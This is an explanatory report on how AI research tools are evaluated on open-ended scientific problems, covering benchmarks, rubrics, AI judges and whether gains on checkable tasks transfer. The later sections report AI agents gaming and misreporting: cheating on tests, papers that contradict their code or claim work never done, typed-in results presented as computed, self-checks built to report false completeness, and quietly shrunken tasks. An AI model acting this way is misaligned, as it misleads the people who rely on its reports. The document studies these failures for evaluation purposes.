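# Evaluating AI research tools on open-ended, ill-defined scientific problems

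## What makes a scientific problem ill-defined, and what AI research tools do

AI research tools are computer systems that do part of a scientist's work. Most run on a large language model, a neural network trained on a large amount of text to generate more text. They search the literature, suggest hypotheses, write and run analysis code, and in some cases carry a project from first idea to finished paper. Evaluating a tool's work is fairly easy when there is a known answer to compare it against. But scientists spend much of their time on ill-defined problems, for which nobody has settled the goal, the permitted methods or the test of success in advance. An evaluator must then decide what a good result would look like, and competent evaluators may disagree.

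Two made-up requests about a catalyst, a material that speeds up a chemical reaction and survives it, show the difference. A chemist might ask a tool to compute the binding energy of carbon monoxide on a particular platinum surface, which is to say how strongly the gas molecule sticks to the metal. Or the chemist might ask it to find out why a platinum catalyst stops working after a few weeks in the reactor. The binding energy is a difference between computed energies:

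E(binding) = E(surface with molecule) − E(bare surface) − E(free molecule)

Once the chemist has specified the surface, the molecule's position on it and the quantum-mechanical approximation, anyone with the software can repeat the calculation and see whether the numbers agree, but there is no comparable check for the problem of the catalyst that is losing activity.

### Simon's distinction

The usual starting point is a paper by Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, called a problem well structured to the extent that it has some or all of these characteristics:

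1. There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a mechanical way to apply it.
2. At least one "problem space" (a formal description of the situations that could arise) covers the starting state, the goal and everything the solver might pass through or consider on the way.
3. A problem space also covers the moves, both the legal ones and any others the solver might consider.
4. The same goes for any knowledge the solver could acquire about the problem.
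5. If solving the problem means acting on the outside world, the description reflects the laws of nature with complete accuracy.
6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

An ill-structured problem is one that doesn't meet the criteria for a well-structured problem. Simon credits Walter Reitman with the first extensive discussion of such problems, which Reitman called "ill defined problems". The two terms mean about the same thing.

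The binding energy problem meets the criteria on this list well, but the fifth less fully, because the calculation only approximates nature. Two people can agree on the number to three decimals and both be wrong about real platinum. The problem is well structured if the goal is to compute the number, but a bit less so if the goal is to describe the metal.

Simon's example of an ill-structured problem is an architect designing a house. The architect starts with no test for a finished design, and nobody could list every material the architect might think of (Simon's own attempt includes ice and camel's hides). The architect makes progress by taking up one piece at a time. When working on the heating, the architect thinks of the coldest night to expect and the heat that the walls will lose, and for a while the problem is quite well structured. Work on the next piece may then upset that structure.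 Simon doubted that even theorem proving is well structured, although a mechanical proof checker supplies the test. Someone stuck on a proof may borrow an idea from outside the formal system, such as an analogy with another proof, which breaks the fourth condition. Simon concluded that the world mostly presents ill-structured problems, which become well structured "only in the process of being prepared for the problem solvers".

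That matters for evaluation because whoever prepares the problem has done some of the research. Suppose the chemist asks the tool to measure the platinum particles in microscope images of fresh and spent catalyst, and to work out whether their growth explains the lost activity. The task is reasonable, but the chemist has already chosen the suspected cause, the instrument and the test. A good score would be evidence that the tool can measure particles, but little evidence that it can diagnose a failing catalyst. Researchers call this a question of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures the ability its makers say it measures.

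Simon is sometimes cited for a sharper distinction between well-structured and ill-structured problems than his 1973 paper draws. *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* (2026) uses the distinction to explain why experienced researchers report that AI often falls short at finding problems worth solving. Simon argued something close to the reverse. He held that the boundary is vague, that the two kinds of problem may differ only in how much knowledge is relevant to them, and that AI would probably need no new kind of mechanism to handle ill-structured ones. The two positions are compatible, since a machine may lack an ability today that it needs no new principle to acquire. But Simon's paper does not support the view that machines cannot solve ill-structured problems.

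In the same year, Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, two planning scholars at Berkeley, described "wicked problems" in social policy in "Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning". A wicked problem has no definitive formulation and no stopping rule, so the planner stops when time, money or patience runs out. Its solutions are better or worse, never true or false, and every attempt has lasting effects, so the planner can't undo it and start again. Rittel and Webber thought natural scientists had easier problems, and one of their examples of a "tame" problem was a chemist working out the structure of an unknown compound. The dying catalyst falls somewhere in between. The chemist can load a fresh sample and start again, which a city can't do with a motorway, but has no rule for deciding when the explanation is complete.

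Taken together, the two papers suggest four things that a problem may lack: an agreed goal, a set of permitted moves, a test of success and a stopping point. The request about the dying catalyst lacks all of them. Whoever takes it on, human or machine, has to decide:

- whether "stops working" means that the reaction slows down or that it starts to yield the wrong product, and how big a change counts;
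- whether the chemist wants to know the mechanism or just wants a catalyst that lasts;
- which suspects to consider: platinum particles merging into bigger ones, sulfur from the feed gas blocking the surface, carbon building up on it, or something that isn't on the usual list;
- whether to make do with the existing reactor logs or run new experiments, and which ones;
- what would count as enough evidence (sulfur on the dead samples is suggestive, while taking sulfur out of the feed and watching the catalyst survive is a lot stronger);
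- what to report if two causes each explain part of the loss;
- when to stop, since "sulfur did it" invites the question of where the sulfur came from.

Providing a fixed dataset removes only some of these choices. The Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* describes a multi-year project to test AI agents on research work. It notes that researchers still choose how to define their variables, prepare the data and analyse them, and that reasonable choices can lead to quite different conclusions.

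### Hard, open-ended and hard to check

Three properties of difficult research problems are easy to confuse, though each can occur without the others. A problem is hard if solving it takes great skill or effort. It is open-ended if the solver must decide what to try, what counts as evidence and when to stop. It is hard to check if nobody has an easy, reliable way to tell a good answer from a bad one.

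The Kepler conjecture holds that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the greengrocer's pyramid of oranges. It was hard by any standard: Johannes Kepler stated it in 1611 and Thomas Hales announced a proof only in 1998. But the goal never moved, and in 2014 Hales and colleagues completed a formal version that a computer could check step by step. By contrast, asking a schoolchild to find something interesting in the town's weather records is open-ended and easy. A search for security flaws in a large program is open-ended too, since the searcher decides where to look and when to give up, yet each reported flaw is easy to check: run the attack and see whether it works. (Whether the search missed anything is another matter.)

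Some questions are easy to answer but hard to check. Anyone can guess in a second whether a paint will last forty years, but checking the guess takes forty years. Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives milder examples: checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers often takes as much work as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Hard-to-check tasks also differ widely from one another. A post on the forum LessWrong, *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, compares the easy/hard split to dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. One commenter there expects AI to automate one kind, tasks that are merely expensive to verify, much sooner than the rest.

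AI researchers often call well-defined tasks "crisp" and ill-defined ones "fuzzy". Jan Leike discussed the terms in "Crisp and fuzzy tasks", a November 2024 post on the blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) follow Leike in treating them as two ends of a spectrum. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result, has clear evaluation criteria, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. It is harder to specify what makes a good output for a fuzzy task, and reasonable experts may disagree, as they do about the implications of a research paper.

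A fuzzy task can still be easy to judge. Hardly anyone could define exactly what makes something a picture of a bus, but people recognise one at once. Bowkis and colleagues therefore use a separate term, "hard-to-supervise", for fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example they give is nineteenth-century physicists' wide acceptance, without supporting evidence, of the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves. The dying catalyst is certainly a fuzzy problem, but it's probably not among the hardest to supervise, because somebody will act on the explanation, and if it's wrong the next batch will most likely die too.

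Tasks can also become better defined. Leike's later essay *Alignment is not solved* (2026) suggests that for some fuzzy research, people could write explicit grading conditions, let AI systems optimise against them, and refine the conditions until they are hard to exploit. This is Simon's "preparing", so the prepared task may again have lost some of what made the original worth doing.

### What the tools do

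Literature assistants search for papers, read them and write a summary with references. For the catalyst problem, such an assistant would summarize published work on platinum catalysts that lose activity. Idea generators propose hypotheses or experiments. *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (Abram, 2026) lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Scientist as one. Data-analysis agents take a dataset and a question, then write and run code to answer it. For the catalyst, an agent might search the reactor logs for a link between sulfur readings and lost activity. The most ambitious systems produce whole papers. The AI Scientist, a 2024 system for machine-learning research, generates hypotheses, writes and runs the code for experiments, drafts a full paper, and ends with an automated review. According to Abram, its successor does not need the human-written code templates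 that the original required.

These jobs overlap, and one product may do all of them. They differ in what an evaluator can check. A reader can look up a reference and rerun an analysis, but may not be able to check an idea until someone tries it. The Center for Open Science instead classifies agents by role: replicating published studies, evaluating completed research as a peer reviewer would, or generating new research. It also divides each role by research stage, into design, conduct, analysis and interpretation.

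A research agent is a model that plans and carries out research steps with tools like web search and code. The model itself only produces output, while the software around it, called a scaffold or harness, runs the code, returns the results, stores notes and supplies instructions. Any evaluation of an agent tests the model and scaffold together, so a weak result may come from either.

### The parts of an evaluation

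Every evaluation has a task, a system that attempts it, an output, a verifier that decides whether the output is good, and a score. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examines the tasks in one benchmark, where agents work at a computer's command line. Each task includes an instruction, a computing environment, a verifier program and a reference solution. As controls, the builders also run the reference solution, which should pass, and an agent that does nothing, which should fail. Without these controls, if every system fails a task, evaluators can't tell from the scores whether it is very hard or broken.

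Benchmark builders have good reasons to prefer well-specified tasks. *Good Benchmarks* (2026) advises them to reject any task with subjective grading. As a rough test of whether a task is well specified, it suggests that two experts who read the task should write verifiers that accept the same solutions. Two chemists would pass this test on the binding energy, given an agreed tolerance. They would fail it on the dying catalyst, because one might accept a strong correlation with sulfur while the other insisted on an experiment with clean gas. The rule keeps benchmarks reliable but excludes most ill-defined research. Cost is another reason to leave out fuzzy tasks, since the LessWrong post *benchmarking real work* notes that the obstacle to including them is grading.

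When no program can verify the work, evaluators often write a rubric, a list of specific conditions for grading it. For the catalyst, a condition might be that the report compares at least two possible causes, or that it tests the favoured cause by removing it. PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, has 8,316 separately gradable items, which its makers wrote with the papers' original authors. *Rubricon* (2026) requires each condition to make sense alone. This rules out "a valid experimental approach not listed above", because a grader who sees the conditions in another order can't tell what "above" refers to. *Into the Unknown* (2026) uses two rubrics for each open problem, one for the scientist's aims and one for conduct that would make a submission untrustworthy whatever its findings.

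Experts can apply the rubric, but they are slow and expensive, and they often disagree on the tasks that are hardest to verify, as Anthropic acknowledges in presenting its own benchmark of research judgement. Many evaluators therefore use an AI judge, a model that grades another model's output. This is cheap enough to repeat thousands of times, but it adds a source of error. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (Zhou and Shbita, 2026) lists instability from such judges among the recurring faults of existing tests. The reported score can also hide choices about grading. Abram doubts that a single number can capture how good a theoretical explanation is, and would grade correctness, plausibility, clarity, novelty and several other qualities separately.

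Contamination can spoil a score even when the verifier works perfectly. A test is contaminated when its questions or answers were in the model's training data or are available to it on the web during the test. If someone has already published the binding energy, a tool may look it up. That can be sensible for a research assistant, but the evaluator can't tell whether the tool could have done the calculation. Unsolved problems avoid contamination, but there may be no answer to grade against. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) partly addresses this by choosing unresolved questions in mathematics and physics with comparatively clear procedures for checking a solution, and by having several AI judges review each argument independently.

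Checkable tasks are used for training as well as testing. In reinforcement learning on checkable rewards, a model attempts a problem many times and a program marks each attempt, such as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The training procedure then adjusts the model so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely. Researchers call it reward hacking when the model earns the mark without doing the intended work. A program can mark a binding energy by comparing two numbers, but marking a diagnosis of the dying catalyst would take a judge whom everyone trusts or a new experiment for every attempt. The LessWrong post *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* gives the standard view that this kind of training favours tasks where good and bad outputs are easy to tell apart, which is one reason to suspect that scores on checkable tasks overstate research ability.

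## Why gains on checkable tasks may not carry over

AI systems have improved fastest on tasks that a program can grade. It's an open question how much of the recent improvement transfers, or carries over, to ill-defined research. There are three independent reasons for doubt: how developers train models, the choices benchmark designers make in advance, and what scoring rules leave out.

### Training needs something to mark

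Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a calculation, and a program marks two as right (1) and six as wrong (0), so the average reward is 0.25. In one common form of reinforcement learning, the training procedure gives each attempt a weight (leaving out a rescaling step):

weight = reward − average reward of the group

The two right attempts get +0.75 and become more likely, while the six wrong ones get −0.25 and become less likely. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need many problems that the model solves on some attempts but not others, each with a check that is practical to run on every attempt.

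A hypothetical training run with 1,000 problems, eight attempts at each per pass, and 100 passes through the set would produce 800,000 answers to mark. A program that takes a second per answer would finish in about nine days on one computer, while an expert who spent an hour on each would need around 400 working years. For the dying catalyst, where the better check is a new experiment, marking each answer would take weeks.

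The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, summarized expert interviews in *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*. According to this summary, researchers can more easily produce a robust reward when the answer is easy to check. Real-world strategic decisions are harder to check because their consequences may take a long time to appear and are hard to trace to any one action. Other decisions depend on taste or intuition, which are hard to rate objectively.

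The argument has two weak points. First, a developer can use an AI judge's mark as the reward on open questions, perhaps with a rubric, as Leike suggested for some fuzzy research. But training then favours whatever the judge marks highly. If the judge gives confident reports higher marks, they get the +0.75 whether or not they are right. Second, a skill learned on checkable tasks can carry over to open ones. A model that has learned to catch its own slips in algebra may well catch them in a catalyst study too. So the argument gives a reason to expect slower progress on open questions, not a complete lack of it.

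### Choices that the benchmark has already made

A typical mathematics benchmark question comes from someone who chose it and knows the answer, and the solver can stop once it has an answer. A mathematician doing research may not know whether a conjecture is true, whether it's worth a year of work, or whether a slightly different conjecture would be more useful. A high benchmark score isn't evidence either way of how well the solver would make those decisions.

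Even a benchmark designed to look like real research has to make many decisions before the model starts work. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents the Scientific Discovery Evaluation (SDE), which resembles real research more closely than most benchmarks do. It includes eight projects in which a model proposes a hypothesis, sees how it fares and tries again over many rounds. Each project comes with a defined space of possible hypotheses, a simulator or other program that scores each one, and a rule for choosing which to carry forward. The model has to search well and may have to abandon an approach, but it doesn't have to ask whether the simulator measures the right thing, because the project's designers have already decided that.

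### What a passing score leaves out

Software is a good place to see how much an automatic check can miss, because programmers already write tests for their own use. In August 2025 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, compared automatic tests with human review of the same work. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from earlier that year, attempted 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. It passed the tests written by the projects' own maintainers on 38% of them, but the people who reviewed its code found none that a project could accept as it stood. Some of the code worked but lacked proper tests or documentation, or was poorly written. METR estimated that a solution that passed the tests needed another 20 to 30 minutes of a developer's time on average, about a third of what the whole task would take a person.

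Even if that counts as two-thirds of the job, the developer still has to read the code to find out which third is missing, because a score of 38% doesn't show it.

A larger study by METR, published in March 2026, also found a gap. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written solutions that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark built from real software fixes. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. Some of the gap may come from the set-up, because the agents, unlike human contributors, could not revise their work after a reviewer's comments. The tasks and reviewers also differed from those in the 2025 comparison, so the two results, "none" and "about half", are not evidence of a trend.

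A pass can be even more misleading if the model cheated to get it. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) mentions that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), METR's update on public models, concludes that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

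In science, the check may cover even less of what the user needs. For example, two chemists may agree on a binding energy that is wrong for real platinum.

### A simple model of research in stages

Suppose that a project succeeds only if four stages all succeed: choosing a question worth answering, designing a study that could answer it, carrying out the study, and interpreting the results. If the stages succeed or fail independently, then

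P(success) = P(question) × P(design) × P(execution) × P(interpretation)

The probabilities below are made up.

| | Question | Design | Execution | Interpretation | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 4.5% |
| Better execution only | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 7.1% |
| All stages better | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 23.3% |

In the second row, the failure rate in execution drops from 40% to 5%. A benchmark that tested only execution would show a large improvement, but the project as a whole still fails about 13 times in 14. Even perfect execution would raise the success rate only to 7.5%, because the other three probabilities multiply to 0.075. The change produces 58% more successes, which might matter a lot to a lab that ran hundreds of projects but would hardly be noticeable to a chemist with one dying catalyst.

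The model's result is very different if the stages improve together. In the third row, the other three stages each gain 0.20, less than execution gained, and the total rises to more than five times its starting value. Broad progress would therefore seem quite sudden to someone who saw only finished projects.

The assumption that the stages are independent is also doubtful. A system might get everything right on the easy projects and everything wrong on the hard ones. In the extreme case, every project with a good question would also pass the other three stages, and the starting success rate would be 30% instead of 4.5%.

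The model can also fail when tests are easy to run, because an agent can then make up for poor judgement by running more of them. If it can test every plausible cause of the catalyst's decline, it doesn't need to guess the right one. Twenty independent projects, each with a 7.1% chance of success, have about a 77% chance of producing at least one success. But unless somebody can recognise that success, the chemist has twenty reports, of which one or two are right on average, and no good way to tell which. Repetition therefore helps much more when the results can be checked.

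### Good answers, bad projects, and the reverse

SDE is useful for comparing parts of a research project with the whole. Experts in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics chose projects that interested them and split these into reusable pieces of reasoning called scenarios, such as predicting the product of a chemical reaction. The benchmark has 43 scenarios with 1,125 questions whose answers a program can score. It also includes eight longer projects.

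The best 2025 models scored 0.71 on the biology questions, 0.75 on materials, and 0.60 on both chemistry and physics. GPT-5 had scored 0.86 on GPQA-Diamond, a popular set of difficult science questions. Song and colleagues treat the difference as evidence of a gap between answering quiz questions and making discoveries. This is fairly weak evidence, because the lower scores might only mean that these questions were harder. The averages also obscure large differences between tasks, such as GPT-5's 0.85 on planning how to make a molecule and 0.23 on working out a molecule's structure from its nuclear magnetic resonance spectrum.

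The comparison between questions and projects is more informative. The top models did well on questions about retrosynthesis, which is planning how to make a molecule by working backwards from the target to available ingredients. But when they had to produce complete routes with several steps, they often proposed invalid molecules or reactions, and they failed to beat traditional software. GPT-4o, an older model without the newer models' step-by-step reasoning, did best of the models tested. Errors adding up over the steps could explain part of the poor performance on complete routes, but not why an older model did best. If each step of an eight-step route had a 0.85 chance of being right, the whole route would be right only about 27% of the time. This is only a rough illustration, because it treats a score on test questions as a success rate per step.

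The opposite happened with transition metal complexes, which are metal atoms with other molecules or ions attached. No model was very good at answering questions about their properties. Yet GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each needed no more than 100 suggestions to find the most polarisable of 1.37 million complexes, meaning the one whose electrons an electric field distorts most easily. They probably succeeded because a program scored every suggestion, so they could use the scores to choose the next ones without knowing much about why one complex scored higher than another.

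In other projects, question scores and project results agreed. Most models did poorly on questions about condensed matter physics and also failed to beat a simple evolutionary algorithm on a project from that field. Overall, question scores only partly predicted project results, and no model came first in all eight projects. Song and colleagues attribute this to the mixture of skills in each project, where weakness in one skill adds uncertainty to everything that depends on it, as in the stage model.

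These results come from a single search method and prompting protocol, on models that are now more than a year old. A bigger limitation here is that the long projects are checkable too. SDE finds patchy transfer from short checkable questions to these projects, and the gap may be wider for the dying catalyst, which has no scoring program. Tests in which researchers grade an agent's attempt at the question from their own unpublished paper come closer to that situation.

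### What experts expected, and what an employer found

The AI Security Institute's interviews covered a wider range of work. *Understanding AI Trajectories* (Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues), the full report behind the summary, combines them with a literature review and an internal workshop to describe the state of AI as of September 2025 and identify eight indicators of progress on its limitations. By then, AI had reached expert level in some fields where results are easy to check, such as mathematics and coding, but lagged elsewhere. Most of the experts agreed that AI systems' failure to produce original, scientifically valuable insights was a major shortcoming. Agents built to write scientific papers mostly recycled old ideas or pursued uninteresting side questions.

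AISI says that it mostly interviewed experts who think that further scaling of language models will be enough to reach artificial general intelligence, by which it means AI able to automate most cognitive labour. The report therefore doesn't represent the whole range of expert opinion. But one would expect these experts to be the most impressed by the models, so their doubts count for a bit more than the same doubts from a sceptic. Those doubts are weaker evidence now, because AI has since solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. Anyone who says that models lack original insight now needs newer evidence, or at least a narrower claim.

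Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, took tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded AI systems on them by the standards it applies to people. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models this way in November. None met the standard for an employee, not even the two named in the title, which had the highest scores on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

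*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October on an earlier round, in which the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. Models did better on clearly defined work like coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments.

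One of the failures fits the stage model well. GPT-6 Astra was running a pilot experiment on other AI models and set too low a token budget, the limit on how much text each model could generate, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. The design mistake led to a misinterpretation of the results, even though the runs went ahead as specified. An ordinary benchmark would have set the budget beforehand, so it would not have revealed either mistake.

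Epoch's staff wrote the tasks and the standards, and results might differ for an economist's or a chemist's work. Hong and colleagues point out that a score of 65% does not mean a model is 65% of the way to doing the job, because models may meet the easier rubric items first. Every one of those outputs would have gone back for revision if a person had submitted it. But models are improving. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, tried the next version and, in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), calls it "almost" general intelligence, with important areas in which it remains well behind people. He adds that its weaknesses are no longer simple errors, which makes them harder to describe.

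### The case that gains do carry over

The speed of the gains is the most striking evidence on the other side. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that Epoch runs and OpenAI paid for. The best score was about 5% when the tier opened in July 2025, according to QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6%, according to the newsletter Latent Space (OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, rounds this to 98%). Epoch revised the tier in between, so the two scores don't come from exactly the same test, but the revision wouldn't account for a change of that size.

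Taken alone, the FrontierMath scores are evidence only about checkable tasks. They are relevant to whether gains carry over because the models had to learn to persist through long arguments and connect ideas from distant fields, skills that would also be useful in a catalyst study. The scores also make it risky to assume that a weakness seen today will still be there next year.

SDE also has some evidence for transfer. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 share the same base model, but R1 reasons step by step before answering, an ability that DeepSeek developed largely by training on mathematics and code. R1 did better in all four sciences and in most scenarios. On questions about a rule of thumb for whether the body can absorb a drug taken by mouth, V3.1's accuracy was 0.65 and R1's was 1.00. All the questions had set answers, so this is evidence of transfer to new subjects but not to open-ended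 work.

Scores on different benchmarks also tend to rise together. Epoch combines many of them into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives that model 166 overall, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. According to a September 2026 data insight from Epoch, the best overall score had been rising by about 14 points a year. If the separate scores rise at about that rate, GPT-6 Astra's software engineering was only around five months behind its mathematics. But developers train their models on both mathematics and software engineering, so the two scores could rise together without either kind of training helping the other.

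In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his forecast largely because of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2024 a model could barely solve problems from a high-school competition, and two years later OpenAI's system solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

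Patel responds to the philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote that there is "very little evidence" that AI systems can ask powerful mathematical questions or find deep new fields to study. Patel doesn't dispute this, but replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. Mathematicians mostly want understanding, so a machine that only answers other people's questions gives them part of what they want. AI companies mainly want to know whether a new recipe makes training cheaper or the model smarter. They can find out by trying it, and they don't much mind if nobody knows why it works. Patel also thinks that a lot of progress in AI comes from combining existing ideas with great persistence. One example is the transformer, the design behind current language models. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that people could have invented it two years earlier.

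This is a strong argument, but it works for AI research because no transfer is needed there. If the goal is a cheaper training run, the problem is closer to the binding energy than to the dying catalyst. (The same isn't true of research on whether the resulting model is safe.) Transfer is needed in the next step, where the improved AI is supposed to match the best experts in every field, including those with no quick check. Patel may be right that much better AI researchers would find a way to train for such fields, but the progress in mathematics is only indirect evidence for this. In a follow-up conversation, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) also says that models still lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive at work.

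### What would separate the two views

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan published nearly the opposite reading in the same week as Patel's essay. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they think how soon its effects arrive will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on AI's capability.

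Both views are consistent with a gap today. Patel grants that progress in mathematics has favoured the parts that are easy to verify, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan grant that models will keep improving. The two sides disagree about whether the gap is growing, which evaluators could test.

To test whether gains on checkable tasks carry over, evaluators could keep a set of open-ended research tasks private and give it to each new generation of models. Specialists would grade the results to a fixed standard without knowing which model produced them. If gains carry over, a jump in scores on checkable benchmarks should bring a jump in these grades within a few months, even in fields where developers have no automatic reward. If the gap is growing, the grades should fall further behind the benchmark scores with each generation.

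The gap between checkable and open-ended work is better measured as a delay in time than in percentage points. A model that scores 97.6% on FrontierMath has almost no room to improve, so even slow progress on open-ended work would seem to close the gap. For the catalyst, evaluators could record when models first match a specialist at measuring platinum particles in microscope images, and when they first match one at finding out why the catalyst stopped working. They would then do the same for other pairs of tasks and see whether the delay gets shorter for newer pairs. Patel's forecast about AI research would be a poor substitute for this test, because it could come true through checkable work alone.

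An AI developer could test for transfer more directly by taking two copies of one model and giving only one of them extra training, all of it on checkable mathematics and code. Chemists would then grade both copies' investigations of the dying catalyst without knowing which was which. If the copy with extra training did better, the improvement would have to be transfer, since that training included nothing about catalysts. The two DeepSeek models are fairly close to such a pair, but Song and colleagues compared them mainly on questions with set answers.

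## Grading open research against conditions set by a scientist

Nobody has an answer key for the dying catalyst, but a chemist who knows platinum catalysts can usually name some things that any acceptable report must include, whatever it concludes. For example, it might have to include results from samples that were never exposed to sulfur, with each measurement repeated three times. These are necessary conditions, so failing any one makes a report unacceptable, but a report could meet them all and still be wrong.

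*Into the Unknown*, the October 2026 benchmark, applies this idea to real research. Ten scientists working with US Department of Energy laboratories proposed 15 directions for follow-up work to their own papers. The directions cover quantum computing, plasma physics, computational chemistry, materials science and scientific machine learning. Nobody had pursued any of them, so a model could not have memorised the results.

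### From a few sentences to a rubric

Each scientist described a research direction in two or three sentences and listed any important constraints. Claude Opus 5 expanded this into a full task description and draft rubrics, which the scientist corrected line by line. The scientists made 112 edits in all. In one draft, the scientist changed a required improvement on the "vast majority" of five test functions to at least four of the five. In another, the scientist replaced a required setting in a simulation program with the physical condition it was meant to satisfy, that an isolated atom has zero energy, so that an agent could meet the condition in some other way.

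The agent receives the original paper and a task description, which lists what the agent must keep fixed, what it may change, what counts as success, which files to hand in and how to behave. It has plenty of computing power and no time limit, and it can try again up to five times. It returns a follow-up paper with the code and supporting records, such as training logs and a plan dated before the final tests.

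By this point the scientist has done much of what Simon called preparing the problem. The agent still has to invent a method, make it work and interpret the results, but it doesn't have to find a question worth asking, so the first probability in the previous section's stage model is already close to 1. The benchmark's makers chose this setup deliberately, because when an agent picks its own question, a weak paper may come from a poor idea, poor execution or both.

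The integrity rubric (for conduct) and the direction rubric (for the scientist's aims) together give three conditions for a valid paper:

- it is honest (it passes the integrity rubric);
- it is complete (it passes the direction items about required deliverables);
- it meets the scientist's bar (it passes the direction items about success).

For each condition, the grader computes

pass fraction = items with the highest rating ÷ all items for that condition

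Under strict grading the fraction must be 1, while a more lenient version requires at least 0.9. An item with a middling rating fails under both. GPT-6 Astra, the AI judge, grades every paper four times, and an item passes only if at least three of the four runs give it the highest rating.

### What happened to 135 papers

Nine agents each attempted all 15 directions, producing 135 papers. None was valid under strict grading. The table gives the average share of rubric items that each agent passed, then the number of its 15 papers that met each condition.

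| Agent | Integrity items | Direction items | Honest, strict | Honest, 90% | Complete, 90% | Scientist's bar, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 83.6% | 11 | 13 | 8 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 4 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 74.9% | 6 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Five others | 54–65% | 44–67% | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |

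The integrity rubric alone ruled out 114 papers. Of these, 90 didn't match their own code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work the agent had not completed. A paper can count in more than one category. Less often, agents used data during development that they should have kept for the final test (23 papers), drew misleading comparisons or conclusions (21), misreported the results of the method they were trying to beat (15), or typed in results and presented them as computed (2).

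Not all of this is dishonesty in the ordinary sense. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 added ten features to its method at a late stage and accidentally left them out of the table describing it. It found the omission itself and corrected the table. A careless human author could easily have published the same mistake, which is much easier to excuse than claiming an experiment that never ran.

On the direction rubric, the most common problem was missing or inadequate files and records, which affected 128 of the 135 papers. Papers could have more than one problem, and 120 departed from the required method or protocol, 104 had inadequate analysis, and 83 missed the scientific targets. The only paper that was complete under strict grading came from GPT-6 Astra. It was also honest, but it didn't meet the scientist's bar.

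To find out why agents with so much time stopped short, the benchmark's makers inspected the recorded steps of 64 runs for three habits they had chosen in advance. Claude Opus 5 proposed examples, and three people checked every label. In 58 runs, the agent accepted a weak check as proof that its work was in order. For instance, Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments out of its schedule, then built its completeness check from the same schedule, so the check reported all 41 scheduled runs complete. In 34 runs, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement but reported this as a limitation, or settled for something worse, when it could have fixed it. In 21 runs, the agent quietly made the task smaller. GLM-5.3 used 16 image filters instead of the required 64 because it expected the full version to be slow, although nobody had set a deadline.

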